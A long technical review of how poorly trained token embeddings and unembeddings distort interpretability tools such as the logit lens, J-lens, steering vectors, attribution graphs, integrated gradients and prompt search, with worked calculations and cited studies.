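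Comparing rows of $U$ with each other gives a different result. Nielsen and colleagues counted how often each token was among the ten nearest neighbours of other tokens by ordinary (Euclidean) distance. The hubs were mostly junk, and their counts did not correlate with token frequency. In OPT, a model from Meta, they included a padding token and a filler entry called "madeupword0000". In OLMo they were word fragments like "remn", "glimp" and "supernat", which look like leftovers of BPE merges. In high-dimensional data most points are far apart, and a point slightly nearer the centre than the rest can become the nearest neighbour of very many others. Interpreting a vector by looking for the closest row relies on this kind of comparison, but a logit lens doesn't.

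In GPT-2, the constant $u_i \cdot \beta$ connects the two kinds of distortion. Readouts that include it favour common tokens on every prompt. Readouts that omit it, such as a plain product of $U$ with a feature or a difference vector, give rare tokens with long rows an advantage they never have in the model's own output. Models with RMSNorm have no $\beta$, so any constant suppression of rare tokens must come from the hidden states, and taking a difference removes most of that too. Common tokens are therefore the main problem in readouts of whole states, while rare tokens are a greater risk in readouts of features and differences, especially when the best scores are low.

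## Building, adding and decoding steering vectors

A steering vector $x$ changes a model's behaviour by plain addition at some layer:

$$h^{\ell} \leftarrow h^{\ell} + \alpha x.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the state away from whatever $x$ represents. Badly fitted token vectors can affect this procedure in three ways. A researcher may take $x$ directly from such a token's row, or compute it from prompts that contain such tokens. Even if $x$ is sound, badly fitted vectors in $U$ can distort the result when a researcher multiplies $x$ by $U$ to interpret it.

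### One coefficient, many strengths

Suppose $x$ is the unembedding $u_i$ and we add it to the normalized final state. The push has length $\alpha\lVert u_i\rVert$, and token $i$'s own logit rises by $\alpha\,u_i \cdot u_i = \alpha\lVert u_i\rVert^2$, so the row's length counts twice. With $\alpha = 5$:

| Length of $u_i$ | Length of the push | Rise in the token's own logit | Rise if the push is rescaled to length 5 |
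|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 15 |

Rescaling gives the steering vectors equal length, but the token with the long row still gains most because $U$ still contains that row. The length of the residual stream also matters. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that a fixed coefficient can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, and expresses steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length.

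Rescaling a poorly trained embedding can't make it meaningful. Adding one of OLMoE's near-zero input embeddings as a steering vector does nothing at any normal coefficient. After rescaling, the same vector shifts activations at full strength, but in its random initial direction.

Steering toward one token also changes the logits of others, since adding $\alpha u_i$ changes token $j$'s logit by $\alpha\,u_i \cdot u_j$. If hundreds of unused rows lie along the common direction $v$, steering toward one of them raises all their logits almost equally. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, derive the same rule for J-lens vectors, which they rescale to the median length of the residual stream before adding. Their test words are all among the 40,000 most frequent English words and are single tokens in five tokenizers, so the experiments barely cover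 under-trained tokens.

Unused rows can also affect a steering vector when it is transferred between models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) transfers steering vectors with a linear map, fitted by least squares to the unembeddings of 100,000 random tokens. In Llama 3, that sample covers most of the vocabulary, including under-trained tokens. The transfer still worked, probably because severely under-trained tokens are a small share of the sample. Least squares gives long rows more weight, so the transfer might work less well for a model with many long unused rows.

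### Swapping two nearly parallel tokens

The spider-to-ant experiment used a swap, which exchanges two tokens' shares of the state. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it, the researchers put the J-lens vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ into a two-column matrix $V$, compute the state's coordinates along them with the pseudoinverse of $V$, and exchange the two coordinates. If both vectors have length 1 and cosine $c$, and $p_s = v_s \cdot h$ and $p_t = v_t \cdot h$, the coordinates are

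$$a_s = \frac{p_s - c\,p_t}{1 - c^2}, \qquad a_t = \frac{p_t - c\,p_s}{1 - c^2}.$$

At $c = 0.99$ the factor $1/(1 - c^2)$ is about 50. With $p_s = 1$ and $p_t = 0.9$, the coordinates are 5.48 and −4.52. If the inner product $p_t$ rises by 0.1 to 1, both coordinates become 0.50, and a change that small could easily be noise.

If the two vectors are equally long, the swap is less fragile than its coordinates, because it is a reflection and can't change the length of the state. But the direction of the reflection depends on the small difference $v_t - v_s$, which may be mostly noise when both vectors are badly fitted.

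Unequal lengths are worse. If $v_t$ is three times as long as $v_s$ in the same example, the swap gives the large coordinate to the long vector, and the part of the state in the plane of the two vectors grows from 1.2 to 14.9. If the vectors were at right angles, the same mismatch would increase it only from 1.3 to 3.0.

Pairs like "Soccer" and "Rugby", which Anthropic's researchers swapped, are unlikely to have a cosine near 0.99. Even the tight cluster of long-s words in Gemma 2 2B has an average cosine of 0.88 in the output matrix, which gives a factor of 4.4. A cosine of 0.99 is more plausible for unused tokens whose rows contain little besides $v$. Few people would choose to swap two of those, but an automated search that tries swaps among high-ranking tokens might.

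### Steering along token frequency

The LessWrong post that finds a token-frequency direction in many models also tests steering with it. The author used linear regression to find the combination of principal components of each model's token vectors that best predicts log token frequency. Across 18 open models and two tiny ones trained on Shakespeare, the correlation was typically about 0.9. It was highest for the Shakespeare models, the only ones for which the author had the actual training text.

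The steering test added multiples of the direction to GPT-2 small's final hidden state. On a prompt that normally gives " Paris", steering strongly toward rare tokens gave " Cologne", and steering the other way gave " London" and then " New". This took much larger coefficients than other directions usually need, so the author concluded that the model makes relatively little use of the feature.

The experiment can't really support that conclusion, because no layers come after the final state, only $U$. The large coefficients show that moving along the direction changes the gaps between competing logits slowly. Adding the direction at an earlier layer would better test whether the model uses it.

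A commenter on the post predicted that such steering would do little, because tokens absent from training get no gradient and contribute only "meaningless jitter". In GPT-2, however, these tokens do get gradients from the output side, because the input and output embeddings are tied. The author replied that the direction works less well for tokens seen only once or twice, and that two such tokens in a Shakespeare model were big outliers.

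### Removing a concept from Qwen3.6-27B

In an Alignment Forum study, researchers who fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.6-27B noticed that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" ranked high when the model read puns or lines of verse. These tokens largely disappeared when the prompt began with "A poem:", and subtracting their J-lens vectors changed what the model did, even though Chinese phrases in the readout of an English sentence look like junk. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the normal model recognized the pun, while the steered one answered with nutrition facts.

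As a control, the researchers subtracted the vectors of random tokens, which had little or no effect on whether the model got the joke. For each prompt and type of vector, they searched for the highest strength that kept the output coherent. A single fixed coefficient would have made random tokens with short J-lens vectors too weak a control. Some of the random tokens may still have had badly fitted vectors. A stricter control would use Chinese phrases of similar frequency but unrelated meaning.

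Projecting the same vectors out of the state (ablation) generally had no effect. The researchers think this is because a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. Suppose the state has a component of size $a$ along the true direction, and the J-lens vector, scaled to length 1, has cosine $\rho$ with that direction. Then

$$\text{left after ablation} = a(1 - \rho^2), \qquad \text{left after subtracting } \alpha \text{ times the vector} = a - \alpha\rho.$$

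With $\rho = 0.5$, ablation leaves 75% of the concept in place. Subtraction with $\alpha = 2a$ can remove all of it, but also pushes the state by $1.7a$ in unrelated directions. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* warns about this error in negative steering. For a badly fitted token vector with $\rho = 0.2$, removing the whole concept would produce an error of $4.9a$, nearly five times the size of the concept.

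A token can also be informative when steering with its own vector fails. The token "gcd" appeared whenever Qwen computed a least common multiple, which suggests that the model divides the product of the two numbers by their greatest common divisor. Steering with the J-lens vector for "gcd" didn't work. The researchers then built vectors for particular divisors, using the model's states on 20 prompts for each. Replacing the vector for 9 with the one for 3 changed the model's answer for the least common multiple of 27 and 90 from 270 to 810, which is their product divided by 3.

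### Odd tokens in contrasting prompts

Steering vectors more often come from a contrast, such as the average state on honest answers minus the average state on dishonest ones. Each state still contains the embedding of the token where the researcher reads it. If all prompts end with the same token, that embedding cancels, however poorly trained it is. If the prompts end with answer letters such as "(a)" and "(b)", shuffling the order of the answers makes their embeddings cancel on average.

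A token that occurs on only one side of the contrast doesn't cancel. If it appears in one of that side's 100 prompts, the average includes about 1% of its effect, but if it is part of that side's template, the average includes all of its effect. Chat markers are the most likely source of this problem. Kimi-Linear's marker for the start of a user's turn has a near-zero input embedding, so a contrast between chat-formatted and plain prompts would include whatever the model does at a position with almost no input. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters in practice.

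A better-documented problem is that hidden states at the first few positions of a text often have abnormally large norms, whatever the token. The Qwen researchers left out the first four positions when fitting their lens.

### Decoding what fine-tuning changed

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on a narrow topic, such as false advice on baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and computed the average difference between their activations, $\bar\delta$, at each of the first five token positions. Adding $\bar\delta$ to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text much like its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

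They decoded $\bar\delta$ with the logit lens and with Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a placeholder. It replaces the placeholder's state with a multiple of $\bar\delta$ and records the model's next-token predictions. At the best position, an AI grader judged 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model and topic. The logit lens did less well.

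Unused tokens might account for part of that gap. The logit lens multiplies a difference vector by $U$, which can raise the logits of unused tokens together. Patchscope runs the remaining layers, which can add back whatever normally suppresses those tokens. But Patchscope also received more tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unused tokens.

Minder and colleagues took two steps to reduce irrelevant tokens. Words in the repetition prompt tended to turn up in the results, so they used three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 16,384 for all three. This removes tokens that come from the prompt, but an under-trained token that $\bar\delta$ itself promotes would survive. They also had the grader choose, from 30 multiples of $\bar\delta$, the one with the most coherent tokens. This gives cleaner lists, so their share of relevant tokens is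 a poor guide to how much junk an ordinary readout contains. Filtering out tokens that look like junk could also remove some that may be relevant, such as the Korean words for "art" and "science", which appear next to "culinary" in one list for the cake-baking model.

Other filters have similar gaps. *How to train your model organism* (2026) discards special tokens and tokens without valid letters or numbers from its J-lens readouts, but " TheNitrome" would pass this filter. *SV-Detect* (2026) decodes vectors that separate AI-written from human text and treats tokens that appear at only one layer as likely artifacts. This is a sensible guard against noise, but a token with a very long row could appear at many layers.

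The length of the decoded vector also matters. When a vector is close to zero, GPT-2's final normalization returns little more than the constant $\beta$, so the list of decoded tokens is nearly the same whatever the vector represents. *Backward Lens* (2024) found this problem when decoding gradients, which can be tiny. Rescaling the gradients before decoding gave more tokens related to the target and fewer unclear ones such as "VIDIA".

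Some steering vectors work well even though the top tokens they decode to are not interpretable. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found words about caution among the top tokens for a vector that makes a model prefer safe options, but nothing interpretable for its other tasks. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that logit-lens scores predict which concepts can be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) argues that they don't predict this for function vectors, which represent a task, such as giving a word's opposite. The two positions are compatible because a concept with a target word has an obvious token to look for, while a task often doesn't.

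Even for single concepts, tokens describe only a small part of the vector. Anthropic's researchers approximated concept vectors from Claude with 16 J-lens vectors each, which captured only 6–7% of the variance. Yet when they swapped concepts using only that part, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally strong swap using the rest of the vector.

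### Why strong steering produces garbage

With a large enough coefficient, almost any steering vector ruins the generated text. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists repeated words, repeated punctuation and placeholder fragments as the usual symptoms. The standard explanation, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers as a hypothesis, is that steering moves the hidden state outside the range that later layers were trained on. Alternatively, the steering vector may raise the logits of under-trained tokens in $U$.

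The second explanation holds in at least one extreme case. If we add $\alpha x$ to the last layer's state $h$ before normalization, then as $\alpha$ grows, $\mathrm{norm}(h + \alpha x)$ approaches $\mathrm{norm}(x)$, and the model's output approaches the logit-lens list of $x$. If an odd token tops that list, the model will produce it on every prompt once $\alpha$ is large enough. Steering GPT-2 along the frequency direction had a similar effect, with extreme coefficients always producing the token that the direction marked as most or least frequent.

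In ordinary steering at middle layers, the first explanation looks more likely, because the typical symptoms consist largely of common tokens. But the direction of the push matters as well as its size. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing one feature made the state 1.57 times as long, with a cosine of 0.64 to the original, and the model wrote fluent filler about strategy. Suppressing several features together gave a ratio of 1.50 and the same cosine, but the output was placeholder text. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) held both the length of the state and its score for the steered concept fixed, and found that moving it in other directions still made the output worse. This effect of direction could come from later layers or from $U$.

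One could separate the two explanations by forbidding the model to output tokens with under-trained output rows and repeating the steering, since such a row can affect the text only if its token gets some probability. The text should become coherent again if the rows caused the problem, but stay garbled if the later layers are computing nonsense. It would also help to record how much probability these tokens receive as the coefficient rises, particularly at the first garbled token, because a bad token that re-enters the input can disrupt everything after it. To test the common direction, one could remove the part of $x$ along $v$, rescale $x$ to its original length, and compare the result with removing a random part of the same size. None of the studies above reports these tests.

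### Steering often fails for other reasons

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three popular methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of them try to replace the examples in a prompt with a single vector. A function vector is a sum of average attention-head outputs that researchers add to the state, and a task vector is a whole hidden state from a prompt with examples that replaces the model's own. The 11 tasks included antonyms, capitals and translation, and the benchmark was the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt:

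| Method | Model–task pairs reaching half of the benchmark | Reaching 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Function vectors can be short compared with the residual stream, so Da Silva and colleagues tried multiplying them by up to 64 and varying the number of attention heads they included. Better settings raised the success rate from 20% to 52%, though the table doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Some vectors needed far more heads than the default. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads.

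Even with the best settings, almost half the pairs fell short of 90%. Poorly trained token embeddings are an unlikely cause, because neither method builds its vector from token rows and the tasks use ordinary words. The researchers compared the models' architectures and found no pattern that explained the failures.

The third method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. It scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. On its own, this score could rank rare tokens above good answers. A token that rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ scores 6.9, while a good answer that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 scores only 1.6. DoLa therefore excludes tokens that are improbable at the last layer. Even so, it helped little outside Llama 1 and Pythia, and it lowered Qwen2 72B's accuracy on TruthfulQA,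 a test of common misconceptions, from 0.44 to 0.39. Da Silva and colleagues attribute these results to DoLa's assumption that factual answers emerge gradually across layers. In the models they examined, right and wrong answers gained probability at the same layer, so the earlier layers provided little useful information.

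## Attributing outputs to tokens and features

Attribution methods trace an output back to its causes, whereas steering changes a hidden state to affect the output. The simplest methods give each input token one score, and attribution graphs also trace the features between the input tokens and the output.

### Gradient times input

Let $x_t$ be the vector that enters the model at position $t$, which is the embedding $e_i$ of whatever token stands there, and let $f$ be the quantity to explain, such as a logit or the loss. Gradient times input gives position $t$ the score

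$$A_t = x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} f = \lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f \rVert \cos(e_i, \nabla_{x_t} f).$$

The gradient changes with the length of a row, so a row twice as long doesn't necessarily get twice the score. The score equals the derivative of $f$ with respect to $s$ when we multiply $x_t$ by $s$, taken at $s = 1$, so it measures the effect of making the embedding slightly longer. The first layer normalizes its input, so this change doesn't affect what that layer computes from the embedding. It only changes the embedding's share of the residual stream in later layers. If a token affects the output only through what the first attention layer copies from it to later positions, its score is therefore practically zero.

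A common fix is to freeze the normalization's divisor, which means treating it as a constant when computing the gradient. Suppose two embeddings have lengths 1 and 0.1, and the first layer adds a perpendicular output of length 1 to each. With frozen divisors, both embeddings get full credit for what the first layer reads, because the short one is divided by a smaller number. In the next layer's input, the long embedding has 0.71 of the total length and the short one has 0.10, so the short one gets about a seventh as much credit for its direct effect on later layers. This difference describes the model fairly, because the layers' outputs outweigh a short embedding sooner.

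Near-zero rows are a worse problem. With the usual constants, normalization multiplies a vector by at most 1,000, so a row with a length of $3 \times 10^{-12}$ gets a score near zero whatever the model does. The score is correct in that the embedding contributed almost nothing. But an ordinary token in the same place would have contributed something, and that missing contribution may be why the model failed.

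Attribution scores that sum exactly to the output don't solve this. In forum comments, James Golden describes detaching the gradient at certain nonlinear steps in Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, so that each model's output becomes an exact sum of linear maps, one applied to each input embedding. If one token had a near-zero row, its term would nearly vanish and the other tokens would get almost all the credit for the output, even if the output was garbled.

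### A baseline made of padding

Integrated gradients compare the prompt with a baseline and average the gradient along the straight path between them. If every position of the baseline holds the vector $b$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (x_t - b) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\big(b + s(x - b)\big)\, ds.$$

The scores of all positions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the difference between the outputs on the prompt $x$ and the baseline $b$. The choice of $b$ therefore determines which difference is being attributed to the positions.

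The padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length, may be a poor choice, even though its lack of meaning makes it seem suitable. Models usually ignore padding during training, so the token's input row may be untrained, unless the developers reuse a trained token for padding, such as the end-of-text token. If the row is untrained, the resulting problem depends on how the model was built.

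If weight decay has shrunk the baseline token's embedding to almost nothing, the path starts near the zero vector. For an input embedding of length 1 with 2,048 entries and a normalization constant of $10^{-6}$, the first layer's normalized input reaches 90% of its full length in the first 9% of the path and hardly changes afterwards. A calculation with 20 evenly spaced points has only about two in this most important stretch. The error is easy to detect, because the scores won't add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, and using more points will reduce it.

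If the baseline token's embedding $b$ still has its random initial value, using more interpolation points won't help. The scores add up correctly, but they measure contributions to the difference between the model's output on the prompt and its output on a series of nonsense vectors. Each score also includes the term $-b$ times the average gradient, so it depends on that random value.

In a tied model, the padding row probably lies along the common direction $v$. Suppose the baseline is a padding row $b = 2v$, and the prompt contains another unused token whose row is $2v$ plus a perpendicular part of length 0.1. Then $x_t - b$ has length 0.1, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary row of length 2 perpendicular to $v$. The unused token will tend to get a small score even if it ruins the answer, because the baseline has nearly the same fault. Repeating the calculation with an ordinary word as the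 baseline would reveal the problem.

### From a prompt to a graph

Attribution graphs apply a similar calculation to every step inside the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) first trains a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and, if the reading exceeds a threshold, becomes active and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the MLP outputs and penalizes feature activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each position.

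The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer test model had 10 million features. With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. That isn't accurate enough to explain the original model, so for each prompt they add the transcoder's error back in. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from that prompt. The result reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly, and every active feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

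The graph has four kinds of node, and a bad token vector could affect each of them differently:

| Node | What it represents | Possible effect of a bad vector |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A token of the prompt | A short $e_i$ has weak direct edges, and a near-zero one has practically no edges |
| Feature | An active transcoder feature at one position | Its label may include tokens with odd unembeddings |
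| Error | What the transcoder failed to reproduce | It may be larger where the input is a rare token |
| Output | The logit of a possible next token | Its incoming edges grow with the length of that token's $u_j$ |

The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight. Leaving out a sum over the layers that the source writes to, the edges from features and embeddings are

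$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, d_s^{\top} J\, w_t, \qquad A_{i \to t} = e_i^{\top} J\, w_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the vector it writes, $w_t$ is the vector the target reads with, and $J$ is the derivative between the two places with all nonlinearities frozen. For embeddings, the formula is gradient times input with a feature's input as $f$, so short and near-zero rows affect the graph in the same way they affect the simple score.

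One of the paper's prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph connects "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying each word's first letter in the right place, and these features promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph treats as fixed. An odd embedding could likewise draw attention to the wrong positions without the graph showing it. A 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends the method to explain attention too.

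Finally, an algorithm prunes the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. An embedding node with no significant edges would be among the first removed, so the reader might never see that the prompt's most unusual token contributed little or nothing.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any trace that reaches one stops there. Errors are likely to be large at under-trained tokens, because training a transcoder on ordinary text does little to reward features for states that almost never occur in it. The transcoder's overall accuracy doesn't show how large these errors are.

 

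In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through the MLP's own neurons instead of training a substitute. They found these neurons to be as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Using them should eliminate reconstruction error, but the circuits still include edges from embeddings.

Bad unembeddings mostly affect feature labels. The tokens that a feature promotes can be misleading, especially when none of them scores high, but Ameisen and colleagues also look at the texts that activate the feature and at its neighbours in the graph. A wrong label changes how people read the graph, but it doesn't change the graph's edges or the results of interventions. When the researchers reversed the features for a final digit of 6 in the sum 36 + 59, the answer changed from 95 to 98.

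### Tokens as nodes

A graph could also use J-lens vectors as its internal nodes, so that every node would already have a name. This requires splitting each state into a few tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does so with gradient pursuit, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the token vector that best matches what is still unexplained and adjusts the weights. It usually allows at most 25 tokens, with no negative weights.

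There are more token vectors than dimensions, so many combinations of tokens can fit a state about equally well. In the paper's measurements of whole states, the chosen tokens never account for more than 10% of the variance, and the rest can change which of two similar tokens is chosen. Suppose a state with 4,096 entries and length 1 contains 25 equally strong, perpendicular token vectors that make up 10% of its squared length, and that everything else is random. A wrong token's vector will then match the state better than the right one's about one time in four if the cosine between the two vectors is 0.95, and about one time in fifty if it is 0.5.

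Picking "colour" instead of "color" does little harm. But unused tokens that share the direction $v$ may have almost identical J-lens vectors, so the choice among them is close to random. Once the method has picked one, little of the shared direction is left to explain, so it is unlikely to pick the others. A reader might become suspicious on seeing several unused tokens together in an ordinary top-ten list, but the decomposition would show only one, which looks more like a specific finding.

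*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) helps to explain when token vectors become alike. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $J_\ell$, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the matching output and input directions, the J-lens vector of token $i$ is

$$J_\ell^{\top} u_i = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(p_k \cdot u_i)\, q_k.$$

A fault in $u_i$ grows along directions with large singular values and fades along directions with small ones. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, all token vectors are mixtures of the same few directions. The J-lens vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, so near misses should be most common there.

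$J_\ell$ can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. Their J++ lens groups similar states, fits a matrix to each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad groups. Listing the tokens in the discarded groups would show whether rare tokens cause some of the noise.

### Connections that do no useful work

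A model represents far more tokens and features than it has dimensions, so some of their vectors overlap by accident. This overlap can produce strange connections even between well-fitted vectors. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines this in a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions. Even if the vectors were random, each token would typically have a cosine of about 0.2 with at least one unrelated token.

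The study rewrites the model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million "virtual weights", which directly connect tokens, positions, features and logits. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". "IN" has a larger direct weight to "utions" than to any other output token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because the contributions from its other paths outweigh this one.

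Two measurements help tell such weights from useful ones. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities on real text, and its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

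The size of a weight does not reliably indicate whether it is helpful. The largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages point to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights point to Chinese punctuation and parts of characters, and they are helpful. Interference affects graphs for a single prompt less than it affects lists of raw weights, because inactive features have no edges in the graphs.

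By these measurements, every weight *from* a token that never occurs in the text scores exactly zero, because the token is never active. A single weight *to* an unused output token scores close to zero, because the token's probability is tiny and one weight barely changes it. Pruning would remove both kinds, which would make the model easier to interpret on ordinary text but would also delete the weights that determine how it responds when someone types the unused token.

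Accidental overlap produces odd pairs scattered across the vocabulary, while a token with a bad vector, here a very long row, should have strong connections to many unrelated features. Counting how often each token appears among the strongest connections and comparing the counts with row lengths would help distinguish the two causes.

### Measurements on rare tokens

Some attribution methods replace a token and measure how much the model's state or output changes. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and measured how far the embedding moved. They used a version of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, trained to classify film reviews. Rarer tokens moved further, and the smallest shifts came mostly from punctuation and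 numbers.

Conti and colleagues suggest that common tokens are more likely to have neighbours with similar meanings. A replacement method could therefore overrate rare tokens simply because it has no close substitutes for them. But the distance between a token's embedding and its substitute's also depends on their lengths. For two embeddings of equal length with a cosine of 0.6, the distance is 0.89 if the length is 1 and 1.34 if it is 1.5. The study doesn't separate the effects of angle and length. Also, a token that is rare in film reviews may have been common in BERT's original training data.

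*No Clustering, No Routing* (Jing Liu, 2025) studies rare tokens as *outputs* in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models. It replaced the activation of each neuron in the last MLP with its average and measured how much the loss changed. The neurons' influence followed a power law for common tokens, but for rare tokens the top 15 to 20 neurons had clearly more influence than the power law predicts. A general increase in the loss's sensitivity on rare tokens can't explain this, because it would raise the whole curve of neuron influence without changing its shape.

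These neurons don't form a separate module. Their activations were no more clustered than those of random neurons, and no single attention head seemed to control them. Disabling the most important head lowered their activation by about 8%, compared with 7% for disabling a random head and 42–45% for disabling all heads in a layer. If this holds more widely, a graph for a rare output token should have a few strong nodes near the end, but no special rare-token circuit leading to them. The paper defines "rare" inconsistently. Its main text splits the sample at the median frequency, which would count many well-trained tokens as rare, while its appendix requires fewer than 100 occurrences in a large web corpus.

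### An experiment that would isolate the vector

None of these studies isolates under-trained tokens in attribution graphs. The experiment seems feasible outside Anthropic, since Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications of the method by researchers from five organizations. Outside researchers may also have to be the ones who run it, because Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing models toward work with nearer-term safety uses.

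A suitable model, such as OLMo v1.7, would have public training data and untied weights. Researchers could choose tokens that never, rarely or often occur in training, match them for length and type of text, and put them into the same prompts, such as a request to copy a username. For each prompt, they would record how much of the influence on the output comes from the token's embedding node and how much from error nodes at its position.

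Next, they would rescale the under-trained rows to the median length and rebuild the graphs, including the attention patterns. If the embedding's influence returns but the answer is still wrong, the row's direction is also wrong. They would then train only those rows on new text containing the tokens, with the rest of the model and the transcoder frozen. If the error nodes shrink, the original rows caused much of the error. If the model now copies the token correctly but the errors stay large, the transcoder probably lacks features for that token, and a better embedding won't make the graph easier to read.

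## Searching for prompts token by token

Prompt search looks for a prompt that produces a given output, whereas attribution traces how a given prompt led to an output. Researchers found the SolidGoldMagikarp token with a prompt search tool.

### How a clustering check found SolidGoldMagikarp

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were building a tool that finds prompts for a chosen completion, to see what a model associates with a word. The tool adjusts the input vectors by gradient descent while keeping them near the embeddings of real tokens. This depends on related tokens having nearby embeddings, as Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. To check this, they grouped the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each token to the cluster with the nearest centre, and looked up the token closest to each centre.

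Rumbelow and Watkins expected to find typical members of each cluster, but the same few strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". These had no apparent connection to the clusters and usually belonged to other ones. Many were among the closest tokens to the mean of all 50,257 embeddings, not to the origin as Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A test of the whole vocabulary left 374 problem tokens, about 133 of them "truly weird". The others were often pieces of words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

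Central tokens kept being chosen because the centre of a cluster can be closer to the overall mean than to the cluster's typical members. Suppose all members of a large cluster are at distance 1 from the overall mean, and their average cosine is $\rho$ once we subtract that mean. The squared distance from the cluster's centre is $1 - \rho$ to a typical member and $\rho$ to a token at the overall mean. If $\rho$ is below 0.5, the central token is closer than a typical member. It can be the closest token to many centres, although it belongs to only one cluster.

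The follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), shows that glitch tokens aren't central in every model:

| Distance from the mean embedding | Average token | " TheNitrome" | Closest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 | Glitch tokens, single bytes |
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.54 | Glitch tokens, single bytes |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 3.32 | Common words such as " It" and " That" |

GPT-2 small has glitch tokens at the far end too, such as "inventoryQuantity" at 5.23. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the models may have started training from different initial values, but the cause is unknown.

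### Snapping to the nearest token

Gradient descent produces vectors that usually don't match any token, so the search has to convert them. The simplest way is to replace each vector $x$ with the nearest row of $E$. If $m$ is the mean row, the squared distance to row $i$ is

$$\lVert x - e_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x - m \rVert^2 + \lVert e_i - m \rVert^2 - 2\,(x - m)\cdot(e_i - m).$$

The first term is the same for every token, and the other two are almost zero for a central row. When an ordinary row is at distance 1 from the mean and $x$ is at distance $r$, the ordinary row is closer to $x$ than the central one only if its cosine with $x$, measured from the mean, exceeds $1/(2r)$. At $r = 1$ the cosine must exceed 0.5, and at $r = 0.5$ the ordinary row can't be closer whatever its cosine.

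This favours under-trained tokens in GPT-J but common words in GPT-2 XL. In an untied model with evenly spread embeddings, the mean embedding is close to the origin, so any near-zero rows are the closest to the mean.

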